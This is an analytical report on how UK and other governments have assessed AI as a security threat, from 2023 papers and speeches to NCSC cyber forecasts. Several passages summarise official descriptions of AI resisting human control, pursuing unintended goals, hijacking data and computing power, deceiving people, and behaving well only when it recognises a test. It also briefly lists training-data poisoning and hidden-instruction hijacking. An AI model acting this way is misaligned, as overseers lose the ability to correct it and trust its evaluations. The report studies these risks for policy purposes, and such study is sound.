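# Government assessments of AI as a national security threat, from the UK's 2023 warnings to 2026

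## How governments assess national security threats

A national security assessment is a government's judgement about what could seriously harm the country, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Governments have long made such judgements about war, terrorism, epidemics and floods. Since 2023 several have also made them about advanced AI, in risk registers, intelligence judgements, forecasts and joint warnings. Most of these documents concern frontier AI, the term the UK adopted in 2023 for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of the difficulty in assessing these models comes from their range of uses. The same model can help a chemist, a fraudster and a tax office, whereas the official methods for assessing danger were developed for narrower things, such as a flood or a terrorist cell.

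Three public bodies come up often in this field. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises the country on cyber attacks and publishes forecasts of them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and publishes their annual joint threat assessment.

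### Risk, threat and related terms

Officials distinguish between risks and threats. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, from October 2023, defines a risk as a situation involving exposure to harm, whether or not anyone intends it. A threat is a risk that comes from an actor with hostile intent. Under these definitions, a flood is only a risk, while a ransomware gang is also a threat.

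AI can cause harm through misuse or loss of control. Misuse occurs when a person or state deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, so it involves an adversary, which security services know how to study. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. This counts as a threat only if one ascribes intent to the system, and the official definitions leave that question open.

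The UK also separates acute from chronic risks. An acute risk is a possible discrete emergency, such as an attack or a flood. A chronic risk is a long-running challenge that gradually erodes security, the economy or society. It can also make acute risks worse, as climate change does by bringing more floods. British officials list AI as a chronic risk, which strongly affects how they assess it.

### Five kinds of official text

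A risk register is a list of the emergencies a government prepares for. It influences government more than other kinds of assessment do, because departments use it to make their plans. The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). In June 2025, the UK government called the NSRA its "single, authoritative articulation of the most serious acute risks". An entry means that the state has accepted a duty to prepare for a risk, but the evidence behind the entry may be weak.

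An intelligence assessment is a judgement by professional analysts, based on secret and open sources, about what is happening or will happen. In the UK, the Joint Intelligence Organisation usually writes national security assessments for the Prime Minister and senior ministers, and the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials, reviews and endorses them. PHIA (2025), the office that sets professional standards for analysts, requires assessments to be free of political influence and fully referenced. Assessments have expert authority, but they are advice that ministers may ignore, and outsiders usually cannot inspect the sources.

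A scientific evaluation reports the results of a test. For example, evaluators at AISI might have a model try to break into a simulated computer network and count how often it succeeds. The evaluation's authority comes from its method, which another laboratory with access to the model could repeat. But the result holds only for that model and that task under those conditions, and it doesn't show whether anyone will use the ability to do harm.

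Civil servants also write discussion papers, which carry a disclaimer that the contents are not government policy. The UK produced one on frontier AI for its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. These papers can include possibilities that no department has accepted, so it is a mistake to quote them as the government's view.

A political speech commits the minister who gives it but has no method behind it. One example is the Annual Resilience Statement, which the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister delivered to Parliament in July 2026 as the government released its new register (Defence Online, 2026). Technical documents can also contain political text. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) opens with a foreword in which the Security Minister promises that, with enough preparation, "the UK becomes unbreakable". The plan describes an assessment only in the numbered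 paragraphs a few pages later, which explain how departments score risks.

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes securitisation, the political act of presenting an issue as a security threat to justify exceptional measures. In their account, someone with standing declares that something people value, such as the state or the economy, faces a threat to its existence. If the audience accepts this, the government can take steps that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. If it does not, the declaration remains only a "securitising move". Politicians can securitise a real danger as easily as an imaginary one, so showing that an issue has been securitised does not show whether the danger is real. Some scholars argue that governments have securitised AI. Supporting that claim requires evidence of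 exceptional measures as well as alarming words. Adding a risk to a planning register is weak evidence, because it mostly leads to routine administration such as exercises and stockpiling.

### How the UK builds its National Security Risk Assessment

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* gives a full public account of how the government assesses risks, and later editions describe largely the same method. Experts from government departments, the devolved governments, industry and universities first help identify risks. Each risk then goes to a lead government department, which has day-to-day responsibility for the subject.

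With expert help, that department describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk after excluding highly unlikely variations. The scenario is a basis for planning, not a prediction of what will probably happen.

The department next estimates likelihood, meaning the chance that this scenario occurs at least once within a fixed period. For accidents and natural hazards the period is five years. For malicious risks it is two, because, as officials put it in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), malicious threats can change much more quickly. The estimate for a hazard rests on data, modelling and expert analysis. For an attack, officials weigh the intent of hostile actors against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and combine all of this into one percentage. The percentage becomes a score from 1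 to 5:

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | above 25% |

Each step up means roughly a fivefold increase.

The department scores the scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions (human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations), then combines the scores. In the 2023 edition, one to eight deaths scored 1 for fatalities and more than 1,000 scored 5. Economic damage ran from millions of pounds at the bottom of the scale to tens of billions at the top.

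Panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, then challenge the results. Officials also attach a confidence rating, which the published charts show as lines extending from the plotted dot.

Officials prepare the public version last. They plot the risks on a grid of likelihood against impact, leave out some secret or commercially sensitive information, and merge the most sensitive risks into groups. Each group is plotted at the average position of its members, so readers cannot work out the score for, say, a cyber attack on the gas network from the dot for cyber attacks on infrastructure. The 2023 edition covered 89 risks, and the 2026 edition covers 95, counting linked scenarios. The full assessment behind the 2023 edition drew on 25,000 pieces of data. In December 2023, the UK government (2023) announced that it had moved to a "dynamic" process, with updates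 as needed. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) was the first public edition to follow it.

### A scored entry: pandemic

The 2026 guide gives the pandemic risk an impact score of 5 ("catastrophic") and a likelihood score of 4, meaning a 5–25% chance within five years. The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic* entry in the online register, which is from an earlier edition, describes the scenario behind such a score. In this scenario, a new respiratory disease spreads, half the population falls ill, 4% of the sick need hospital care and 2.5% die. In a population of about 67 million, that means about 1.34 million hospital patients and up to 840,000 deaths. The emergency stage lasts at least nine months. The entry also lists variations, such as a new coronavirus or a sexually transmitted infection, and what a response would need, from contact tracing to vaccine development.

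The figure of 840,000 deaths assumes an unmitigated pandemic, in which neither government action nor changes in behaviour slow the disease. The likelihood applies to this severe scenario, not to pandemics in general. On the 2023 indicators, an event that killed 1,001 people would get the same fatality score as one that killed 840,000. The method therefore sorts ordinary emergencies well but barely distinguishes a disaster from a civilisational catastrophe.

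The register had warned of a pandemic for years before Covid-19, but its scenario resembled influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found, among other flaws, that planning relied too much on that single scenario and dealt with the impact of a disease instead of preventing its spread, according to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service trusts. The inquiry recommended moving away from single worst-case scenarios towards a wider range. Entries now include variations, but in 2026 the Cabinet Office still described one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk.

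### The probability yardstick

Intelligence analysts express likelihood in words, each of which stands for a range of probabilities. They prefer words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would suggest more precision than they have. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed the first common scale in the early 2000s, according to the UK government. The current version appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The table shows the full scale alongside judgements from the 2023 assessment of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

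| Term | Approximate probability | Example from the 2023 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | none |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Generative AI fully automates computer hacking by 2025 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Generative AI speeds up some converging technologies, such as quantum computing, in the period to 2025 |
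| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Physical security risks rise as AI enters more physical systems |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals adopt generative AI as fast as the general population |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Developers release larger, higher-performing language models |

Some of these terms can mislead readers who take them in their everyday sense. In the judgement about hacking, "unlikely" meant that full automation had roughly a one-in-three chance, so a minister who heard it as "no" would have misunderstood the advice. The range for "realistic possibility" ends just below 50%.

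To make such a judgement checkable, a reader has to specify the range, the event and the deadline. The range is easy to specify, but the event depends on what "fully automate" means, including whether a system counts if a human picks the target. The deadline is also unclear, because "by 2025" could mean the start or the end of that year. Elsewhere in the same assessment, the officials wrote of "the next 18 months", which from October 2023 runs to about April 2025.

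Analysts may have been right to call an event "unlikely" even if it happens, since events with a 30% chance happen quite often. A fair test of their judgement has to cover many events. Of twenty events that analysts call unlikely, five to seven should occur. If fifteen occur, the analysts are underestimating how likely such events are.

Many official statements are too vague to test. One example is the remark in the 2023 assessment that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026. The yardstick does not include "could", and the official guidance warns analysts against phrasing that implies a judgement without making one. Analysts also separately rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, depending on how sound its basis is. They can judge an event highly likely with low confidence, meaning that new information might easily change the estimate.

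The register's scores do not match these words exactly. A likelihood score of 5 covers everything above 25%, which spans most of the yardstick, from "unlikely" to "almost certain". The 2023 edition also listed "highly unlikely" as 5–25%, a wider range than analysts use.

### Why AI fits the method badly

Departments can estimate the frequency of river floods from decades of records, but they cannot do the same for national-scale AI disasters because none has yet occurred. The alternative formula, used for attacks, requires a judgement of hostile actors' capability, which a new model can change within months, well inside the two-year assessment period.

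Choosing a scenario is even harder, because AI's possible harms differ from one another more than the forms of a pandemic do. AI could help someone write malicious software, spread large numbers of fake videos during an election or assemble instructions for a weapon, and each of these would belong to a different department. Officials must also discard highly unlikely variations, but experts disagree about which AI scenarios are far-fetched, whereas they broadly agree about floods. Deciding which AI scenarios are plausible therefore settles much of the argument before any scoring starts.

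The UK has treated AI mainly as a chronic risk. According to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review*, the 2023 edition of the National Risk Register dropped chronic risks from its scored entries on the recommendation of the Royal Academy of Engineering. It kept a short description of AI as an example, which acknowledged that the implications span "chronic and acute risks". In *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question, Dan Jarvis (2026) confirmed that AI was still a chronic risk in the 2025 edition and pointed to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

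This is defensible because the NSRA is used to prepare for consequences that many risks share. Hospitals, for example, need generators in a blackout whether a storm or an AI-assisted attack caused it. Whenever departments update their assessment of an acute risk, they must also show how chronic risks such as AI affect it. But planning by consequence helps with response far more than with prevention, and the Covid-19 Inquiry found a similar fault in the pandemic plans.

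The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 risks, including AI, without giving likelihood scores. It argues that probabilistic impact assessment works less well for systemic, enduring problems, and uses literature reviews, workshops on possible futures and maps of how risks interact instead. It states that the exercise "is not about predicting the future". This is a reasonable way to help planners think, but without likelihood scores the analysis is hard to check against later events. Official claims about AI that can turn out wrong appear in the intelligence assessments, where analysts attach standard probability terms and sometimes dates.

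## The UK's warnings of 2023

Between March and November 2023, British ministers and officials described the dangers of AI in a policy review, a risk register, three analytical papers, a prime ministerial speech and an international declaration. These texts had different purposes and their wording varied a good deal, so a reader's impression of what the government believed about AI will depend on which of them they read.

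In March 2023 the UK government published the *Integrated Review Refresh 2023*, an update of the country's security, defence and foreign policy. According to a later summary by officials, ministers observed that Britain's areas of strategic advantage, including AI, also bring some vulnerability. They promised a new process for assessing chronic risks. In a white paper on AI that year, the government promised a "central risk function" to identify and monitor the technology's risks.

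The UK government published its new National Risk Register on 3 August. A week before it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it released three papers on frontier AI, which the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, introduced in a speech on 26 October. The countries at the summit agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

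### What the August register did

The press gave conflicting accounts of the register. OODA Loop, a security news site, reported that the government had "officially classed" AI as a security threat to the UK for the first time, and The CyberWire relayed a similar report from CSO Online. But Owen (2023), in *Climate change dropped from government risk register*, wrote in Civil Service World that the government had "dropped" several chronic risks from the register, including climate change, organised crime, antimicrobial resistance and AI.

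The opening chapters of the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) mention AI in three places. In the foreword, the Deputy Prime Minister, Oliver Dowden, named it among the technologies that bring opportunities "but also a number of risks". A page on chronic risks introduces AI as "another risk being examined by the government" and gives two examples of harm, which are more misinformation and disinformation, and a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handles the technology badly. A short box two pages later mentions "uncertainty about its transformative impact" but mostly covers the benefits of AI and the policies already under way, such as a taskforce to speed up its use and the coming summit.

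AI is not among the register's 89 assessed risks and does not appear on its grid. It received no reasonable worst-case scenario, likelihood score or impact score. Owen was therefore closer to the truth, although "dropped" suggests that AI once had a scored entry. "Security threat" was wrong by the government's own definitions, since a threat needs an actor with hostile intent and officials had called AI a chronic risk. The claim that this was the first time is harder to settle. Officials introduced the boxes on climate change, antimicrobial resistance, organised crime and AI as examples of chronic risks "previously found in the NRR", which suggests that AI had appeared before, but the phrase "another risk being examined" reads as if AI were an addition.

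Officials finished the classified assessment behind the register in autumn 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November, so the scored risks could have taken little account of the systems that made AI a political subject in 2023. The grid gives cyber attacks on infrastructure, for example, a moderate impact and a 5–25% chance within two years, but it does not show how much of that chance, if any, comes from AI.

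The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, welcomed the planned central risk function but was quick to object that AI was "missing from the acute risks". CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* lists accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation as acute harms that AI could make worse. It also asks for assessments of chronic risks that look 15 to 25 years ahead. Tech Monitor quoted the Labour MP Darren Jones as complaining that the register "barely mentioned" AI. He wanted a sub-committee of the National Security Council to track the subject. Both critics described the register fairly, but a scored entry for AI would have required officials to agree on one plausible AI emergency, and the October papers show that they were far from agreement.

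### The intelligence-based forecast

Sunak told his audience that the October papers included "an assessment by the UK intelligence communities", meaning *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*. The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), more cautiously describes that paper as drawing on sources "including intelligence assessments". The other sources were existing and new research, expert opinion and open material. The paper uses the vocabulary of intelligence analysis, but outsiders cannot tell which of its judgements rest on secret reporting.

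The UK government defined "safety and security" broadly, as the "protection, wellbeing and autonomy of civil society and the population", so the term covered fraud and child sexual abuse images as well as attacks on the state. It also defined AI broadly, as a machine-driven capability to achieve a goal by performing cognitive tasks. Officials defined frontier AI too, but their paper was mainly about generative AI, which includes cheap voice-cloning and image tools that are far less advanced than frontier models.

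The paper excludes all military uses of generative AI, including weapons systems, military command and how armed forces might use the technology against one another. It also stops at 2025, because progress was fast and experts had not agreed on how to measure and compare models. Its conclusion that "the aggregate risk is significant" therefore covers only civilian dangers over about two years.

*Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* sorted the dangers into three overlapping domains. It assessed digital risks, such as cybercrime and hacking, as the most likely and the highest in impact to 2025, although generative AI would also improve digital defences. Political and societal risks, meaning the manipulation and deception of populations, would grow to match the digital ones. Physical risks would probably rise as companies and public bodies built AI into infrastructure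 and buildings.

The paper then names six risks. The first is cyber attack, where generative AI could help attackers write tailored phishing messages and copy existing malicious software. Its ability to find new vulnerabilities and evade detection was much less mature. Under "increased digital vulnerabilities", the paper lists new ways to attack organisations that adopt AI: corrupting training data, hijacking a model's output through hidden instructions, and extracting sensitive data from a trained model.

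Two more risks concern what people believe. "Erosion of trust in information" covers fake media and automated accounts, which could affect politics, financial markets and criminal trials. "Political and societal influence" covers persuasion, including propaganda tailored to individuals. Officials noted that generative AI tools had already proved able to persuade people on political issues.

"Insecure use and misuse" does not require an adversary, because misuse here includes carelessness. An organisation might leak data through a badly secured system or base decisions on false information generated by a model. If many critical services relied on the same few suppliers, one failure could spread to others. The last risk, "weapon instruction", is that AI could help violent groups assemble knowledge about physical attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones. Officials added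 that attackers would still need components, equipment and practical skill, but that these barriers had been falling.

Loss of control is not among the six. The closest statement in the paper is that the unpredictability of AI systems may lead to unanticipated risks.

The paper's central claim is that, by 2025, generative AI was "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones". This is plausible for most of the list, since fraudsters and propagandists already had their aims and methods, and AI mainly reduced their costs. The claim also had a practical appeal, because departments could extend existing plans to deal with larger versions of familiar dangers. But officials also expected the speed and scale of some threats to increase "sharply", and they thought it almost certain that unforeseen threats would emerge. Those qualifications made the paper's overall view compatible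 with almost any outcome. A wave of AI-assisted fraud would count as amplification, and a new kind of attack would count as one of the unforeseen threats.

The individual forecasts are easier to test. The table lists the main ones, with the probability range for each term and the evidence that would show whether each forecast was right.

| Forecast, for the period to 2025 | Term and range | Evidence that would settle it |
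|---|---|---|
| Open-source models become more capable than the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | Test results for both on the same tasks |
| Generative AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely, 25–35% | A documented intrusion with no human step |
| The pace of technological development slows | Unlikely, 25–35% | A measure of pace chosen beforehand |
| Generative AI speeds up some converging technologies, such as quantum computing or biotechnology | Realistic possibility, 40–50% | An estimate of progress without AI |
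| Political activists and lone actors use generative AI for their own ends | Likely, 55–75% | Documented cases |
| Physical security risks rise as AI enters more physical systems | Likely, 55–75% | Counts of failures and attacks |
| Criminals adopt generative AI as fast as the general population | Highly likely, 80–90% | Usage data for criminals as well as the public |
| Criminal use makes scams, fraud, ransomware and similar crimes more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely, 80–90% | Crime figures that separate out the effect of AI |
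| Governments lack full insight into the progress of private companies | Highly likely, 80–90% | Later disclosures of what companies knew |
| Less skilled attackers carry out attacks that were previously beyond them | Almost certain, 95–100% | Cases where the attacker's earlier ability is known |
| Dependence on physical supplies continues to hinder sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certain, 95–100% | A well-documented attack that AI made easy despite this |
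| Developers release larger, better-performing language models | Almost certain, 95–100% | Release records |

Many of the confident forecasts predict only the direction of a change, not its size. The one about activists, for example, was right once a few of them had used a chatbot to write leaflets. The forecasts about hacking, open-source models and physical supplies were easier to prove wrong, since a clear counter-example could have emerged within two years. The forecast about supplies is also the most reassuring in the paper, as analysts were close to certain that terrorists would still struggle to obtain materials, even with a model's help.

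Some statements do not fit on the yardstick. Officials wrote that criminals would be "less likely" to use generative AI successfully to create new kinds of malicious software, which is a comparison with other crimes and gives no probability.

### The discussion paper

Officials wrote the UK government's *Frontier AI* as background reading for the summit. They showed it to eight outside reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophic danger, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic. The reviewers commented on the text without endorsing it. *Frontier AI* states that it "focuses on evidence for risks", so its one-sidedness is partly deliberate. Officials also called a loss of trust in AI the "overarching risk", because distrust could permanently deny people its benefits.

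UK officials were describing the technology of late 2023. Companies had begun to connect language models to web browsers and other tools so that the models could carry out tasks in many steps. These AI agents often got stuck in loops or failed at a crucial point. Safety testing was "ad-hoc", with no established standards, and users kept finding abilities that developers had missed. Officials also thought competition gave companies too little incentive to invest in safety, because society would bear much of any harm.

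The paper's discussion of societal harms covers the quality of public information, disruption to jobs, and bias. The UK government acknowledged that many of the harms to public information were older than AI. It cited an Ofcom study in which 30% of British adults who go online were unsure whether what they read was true or did not consider the question. It also reported studies that found IT, finance and law most exposed to the AI of the time. It explained that deleting race and sex from training data generally fails to prevent bias because a model can infer them from names, places and other details.

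Officials divided misuse into weapons science, cyber attack and disinformation. The passage on weapons is more hesitant than later quotations suggest. Officials wrote that frontier models could give some laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, and might make specialised biological design tools easier to use. But it was unclear whether the models helped a malicious person more than a web search would, because studies had not controlled for this. Officials judged the effect on biological and chemical security in 2023 "still limited". Later research has tried to measure uplift, the added ability to do harm that a person gains from an AI system.

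Officials judged that current models gave cyber attackers limited help, because they often produced false information, but that frontier AI was likely to make existing cyber risks significantly worse. They expected defenders to benefit too, but feared that defence might lag for a time, since finding and fixing weaknesses automatically could require better models than attackers needed.

On disinformation, they cited an experiment reported by OpenAI in which people could tell the largest GPT-3 model's text from human writing only about 52% of the time. They also noted that disinformation written by people was already cheap. This weakens the case for alarm, because making it cheaper may change little.

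The section on loss of control describes two ways it could happen, which rest on quite different assumptions. In the gradual version, which doesn't require an AI system with aims of its own, people hand over decisions a little at a time. Organisations already use systems that cause unintended harm, such as recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content. They keep using them because the systems are cheap or work at least as well as people. Competition rewards further delegation, and users tend to trust automated advice too readily. As the economy comes to depend on AI, taking decisions back becomes harder. Society might then struggle to change course even after many people had recognised the problem, as with climate change.

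Officials also considered a scenario in which an AI system acts to increase its own influence. For this to happen, they said, the system must be disposed to reduce human control and capable of succeeding despite countermeasures. A malicious person might give it such an objective. The disposition might also come from training. Developers cannot write complex goals directly into code and have to teach them indirectly, so a system may learn a goal that nobody intended. Many such goals would be easier to achieve with less human interference, and a system that consistently pursued one might resist control without being instructed to.

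Officials cited early signs of capability. Larger models lied more persuasively in simple deception games. In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model built to express a particular opinion, and many later reported views closer to that opinion. Models also had some hacking skill. No system could yet copy itself and keep running independently on the internet, though some could do parts of this.

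The paper covers the objections more briefly. Many experts thought a catastrophe very unlikely. Some doubted that anyone could judge how plausible such hypothetical scenarios were, and others believed that sufficiently capable agents would never exist or would be easy to control. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would also have to gain power over something important, such as military or financial systems. Experts also disagreed about timing. In some surveys, machine learning researchers put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035 above 10%, but many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match general human ability within twenty years.

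The case for concern depended on a chain of steps, and researchers had laboratory evidence for a few of them. Much of the case against it was experts' doubt that the remaining steps would ever occur. The main question was whether behaviour that researchers had provoked in small experiments would persist and grow in stronger systems, and there was not enough evidence in 2023 to answer it. Officials called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", offered no probability and recommended more research.

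### The scenarios for 2030

*Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) presents five scenarios for 2030. It was produced by the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. The Office consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023, and over 30 contributed to the scenarios. It began with five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. It then worked out which combinations were plausible.

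In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers combine existing tools into highly autonomous agents in the late 2020s. Some agents hijack data and computing power to complete their tasks, and by 2030 intelligence services are finding terrorist groups that want to use the agents to develop biological weapons. In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a large commercial laboratory launches a system that it presents as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, one that matches people at almost any intellectual task. The system passes its safety checks, but evaluators cannot tell whether it is behaving well only because it recognises a test.

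The remaining three scenarios assume much less capable AI. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", most operators trust the systems to work as expected, and the damage comes from unemployment, inequality and a public backlash. In "AI 'Wild West'", many moderately capable systems lead to so much fraud, impersonation and theft of trade secrets that the authorities cannot keep up. "AI Disappoints" describes a slowdown in which investors turn to fusion and quantum computing. Even in this scenario, criminals target vulnerable people and officials act on inaccurate outputs.

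The UK government's five scenarios all describe troubled outcomes, but they do not indicate how likely a good outcome is. The government excluded any future that was largely benign, and it deliberately left new government interventions out of every scenario so that policymakers could test their own ideas against them. Readers who skip the introduction might therefore conclude that government scientists expected things to go badly. The scenarios do show that officials thought serious harm was possible even if AI progress stalled, which debates about superintelligence tend to overlook.

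The same paper has the most careful official wording of 2023 on existential risk, which it defines as human extinction or societal collapse. According to the paper, there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that frontier AI could pose such a threat if it were misaligned, misused or poorly controlled. Many experts considered this "highly unlikely". On the intelligence yardstick, that phrase means a 10–20% chance, which would be extraordinarily high for extinction. However, the phrase here describes the experts' opinions, and the body of the paper uses "very low likelihood" instead.

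Evidence can also "rule out" few unprecedented dangers, so the sentence supports further study but provides little reason to believe that the event will happen. According to the paper, a system would need influence over something like weapons or financial systems, and it would have to defeat attempts to correct it or switch it off. It might pursue a harmful goal, fail after one company's model had come to run several key systems, or become indispensable to society.

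### Sunak's speech and the Bletchley Declaration

Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the papers provided "a stark warning", though some of his examples went beyond the papers. The Declaration that the countries agreed six days later was milder than the speech in most respects.

| Subject | October papers | Sunak's speech | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | AI can help assemble knowledge; materials, equipment and practical skill remain obstacles | AI "could make it easier to build" them | Special concern about "biotechnology"; no mention of weapons |
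| Terrorism | Physical supplies almost certainly still hinder sophisticated attacks | "Fear and destruction on an even greater scale" | No mention; refers to "intentional misuse" |
| Loss of control | Disputed in two papers, absent from the intelligence-based one | Humanity could lose control "completely" in the most unlikely cases | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
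| Worst outcome | Insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat | Quotes a warning about extinction | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Bias and unfairness | Covered among the societal harms | Brief mention, as a subject for testing | Affirms the urgency of addressing them |

On weapons and terrorism, Sunak described the danger but not the obstacles. Those obstacles were among the most confident judgements in the intelligence-based paper, so omitting them changed the meaning. He was more careful about loss of control. He called it the most unlikely case, said that some experts thought it would never happen, and told people that they did not need "to be losing sleep over" it. But he introduced the subject directly after mentioning an assessment by the intelligence agencies, so a listener could easily have assumed that they had warned of it. In fact, it had been raised by the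 discussion paper and the Government Office for Science, not by the paper that drew on intelligence.

The word "extinction" came from a statement that hundreds of AI experts had signed earlier in 2023. Sunak quoted their view that reducing the risk should be "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement called for attention to the risk without estimating how large it was. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) turned this into a claim about scale in its headline and attributed it to Sunak.

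His main argument for acting was that the risks, however unlikely, would have incredibly serious consequences, and that "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves" had warned of them. But advice that the UK government had just published gave reason for caution about such warnings. The Government Office for Science cautioned that AI companies need to attract investment and benefit when people believe their models are powerful, and that these incentives were "highly likely to influence the public and private statements from industry figures". A company's warning that its product might end the world may be sincere, but it also presents the product as very powerful.

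The speech resembles what scholars of securitisation describe, since a head of government told the public that AI might threaten human existence, but exceptional measures did not follow. Sunak announced a public institute to test models, which became AISI, and proposed an international panel of experts. He rejected hasty regulation, arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

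The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) needed the agreement of 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The Declaration's most quoted sentence refers to potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The text does not contain the words "extinction", "existential", "superintelligence", "terrorist" or "weapon". Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the signatories had agreed that AI poses a "potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The Declaration has no such phrase, and a catastrophe could be far too small to threaten humanity as a whole.

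The Declaration went further than the earlier texts in two respects. The discussion paper had excluded powerful specialised systems, such as the protein-prediction program AlphaFold, because they could not perform a wide enough range of tasks, but the signatories included specialised AI that could cause comparable harm. They also treated fairness, privacy and the mitigation of bias as urgent and "critically important". They made looser commitments, resolving to cooperate and build a shared scientific understanding, and encouraging developers to be open about their testing plans. Each country remained free to choose its own rules.

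### The objections of 2023

Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that experts thought the government put too much weight on speculative catastrophe and too little on harm that AI was already doing. *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence* (Gill and Shepley, 2023), written for the Institute for Government think tank, noted that the summit would concentrate on international risks and argued that preparing Britain itself for AI needed much greater attention.

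The UK government answered in a press release that the summit would also discuss election disruption, bias, crime and online safety, and that other forums were already working on further risks. The papers partly support this answer. The discussion paper covers societal harms at length, and the intelligence-based paper ranks cybercrime and fraud above everything else to 2025. But according to the same press release, the summit would "focus on" misuse by non-state actors and loss of control, with discussion of the wider effects as an addition. The critics therefore had a point about the government's attention, although the written analysis was broader than they allowed.

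The Government Office for Science had already partly conceded the argument. It wrote that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient", and that measures against today's harms were likely to be good preparation for later ones. This reasoning works well for fraud or bias, where future problems may be larger versions of current ones, but less well for a system that conceals its abilities from evaluators, because better fraud prevention would do little to stop the concealment.

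Another objection was that the companies had shaped the agenda. Sunak's speech gives this some support, since he cited developers' warnings as a reason to act, promised to deepen partnerships with them and declined to rush into regulating them. The UK government had also warned in the scenarios paper that a few companies with closed models might gain "disproportionate influence over their regulation". It added that many of those predicting the imminent arrival of AGI had a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally could not inspect the models.

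Sunak replied that the state would do its own testing. He said that only the companies were examining their models for danger, and that the government should not rely on them "marking their own homework". That is a reasonable answer to the charge of dependence, and neither the speech nor the papers show that a company changed any official conclusion. The weakness of the plan was that the new institute would rely on companies to grant access voluntarily. Sunak said in the same speech that they had "trusted the UK with privileged access to their models", and he announced no law that would oblige a company to hand over a model.

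## Cyber attack and critical infrastructure: forecasts and outcomes

Official forecasts about AI are easiest to check when they concern cyber attack. In 2023, the UK government judged that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025. The NCSC published two longer forecasts, in January 2024 and May 2025, using the same probability yardstick. By December 2026, there were enough test results and real incidents to grade most of these judgements.

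### The forecast of January 2024

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, covered the following two years. It judged that AI would almost certainly increase the number of cyber attacks and make them more damaging, but that some attackers would benefit much more than others. It also set out the uplift expected at each stage of an attack.

| Stage of attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, activists |
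|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (researching the target) | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deception, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Tools (malicious software and exploits) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Lateral movement (spreading through a network) | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
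| Exfiltration (taking data out) | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The ratings, in ascending order, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift", so "moderate uplift" is a smaller gain than "uplift". The table measures improvement rather than ability, so a novice who improves a great deal may still be far less dangerous than a state that improves slightly. One cell, "realistic possibility of uplift", gives a 40–50% chance of a gain, while the others state a gain without a probability.

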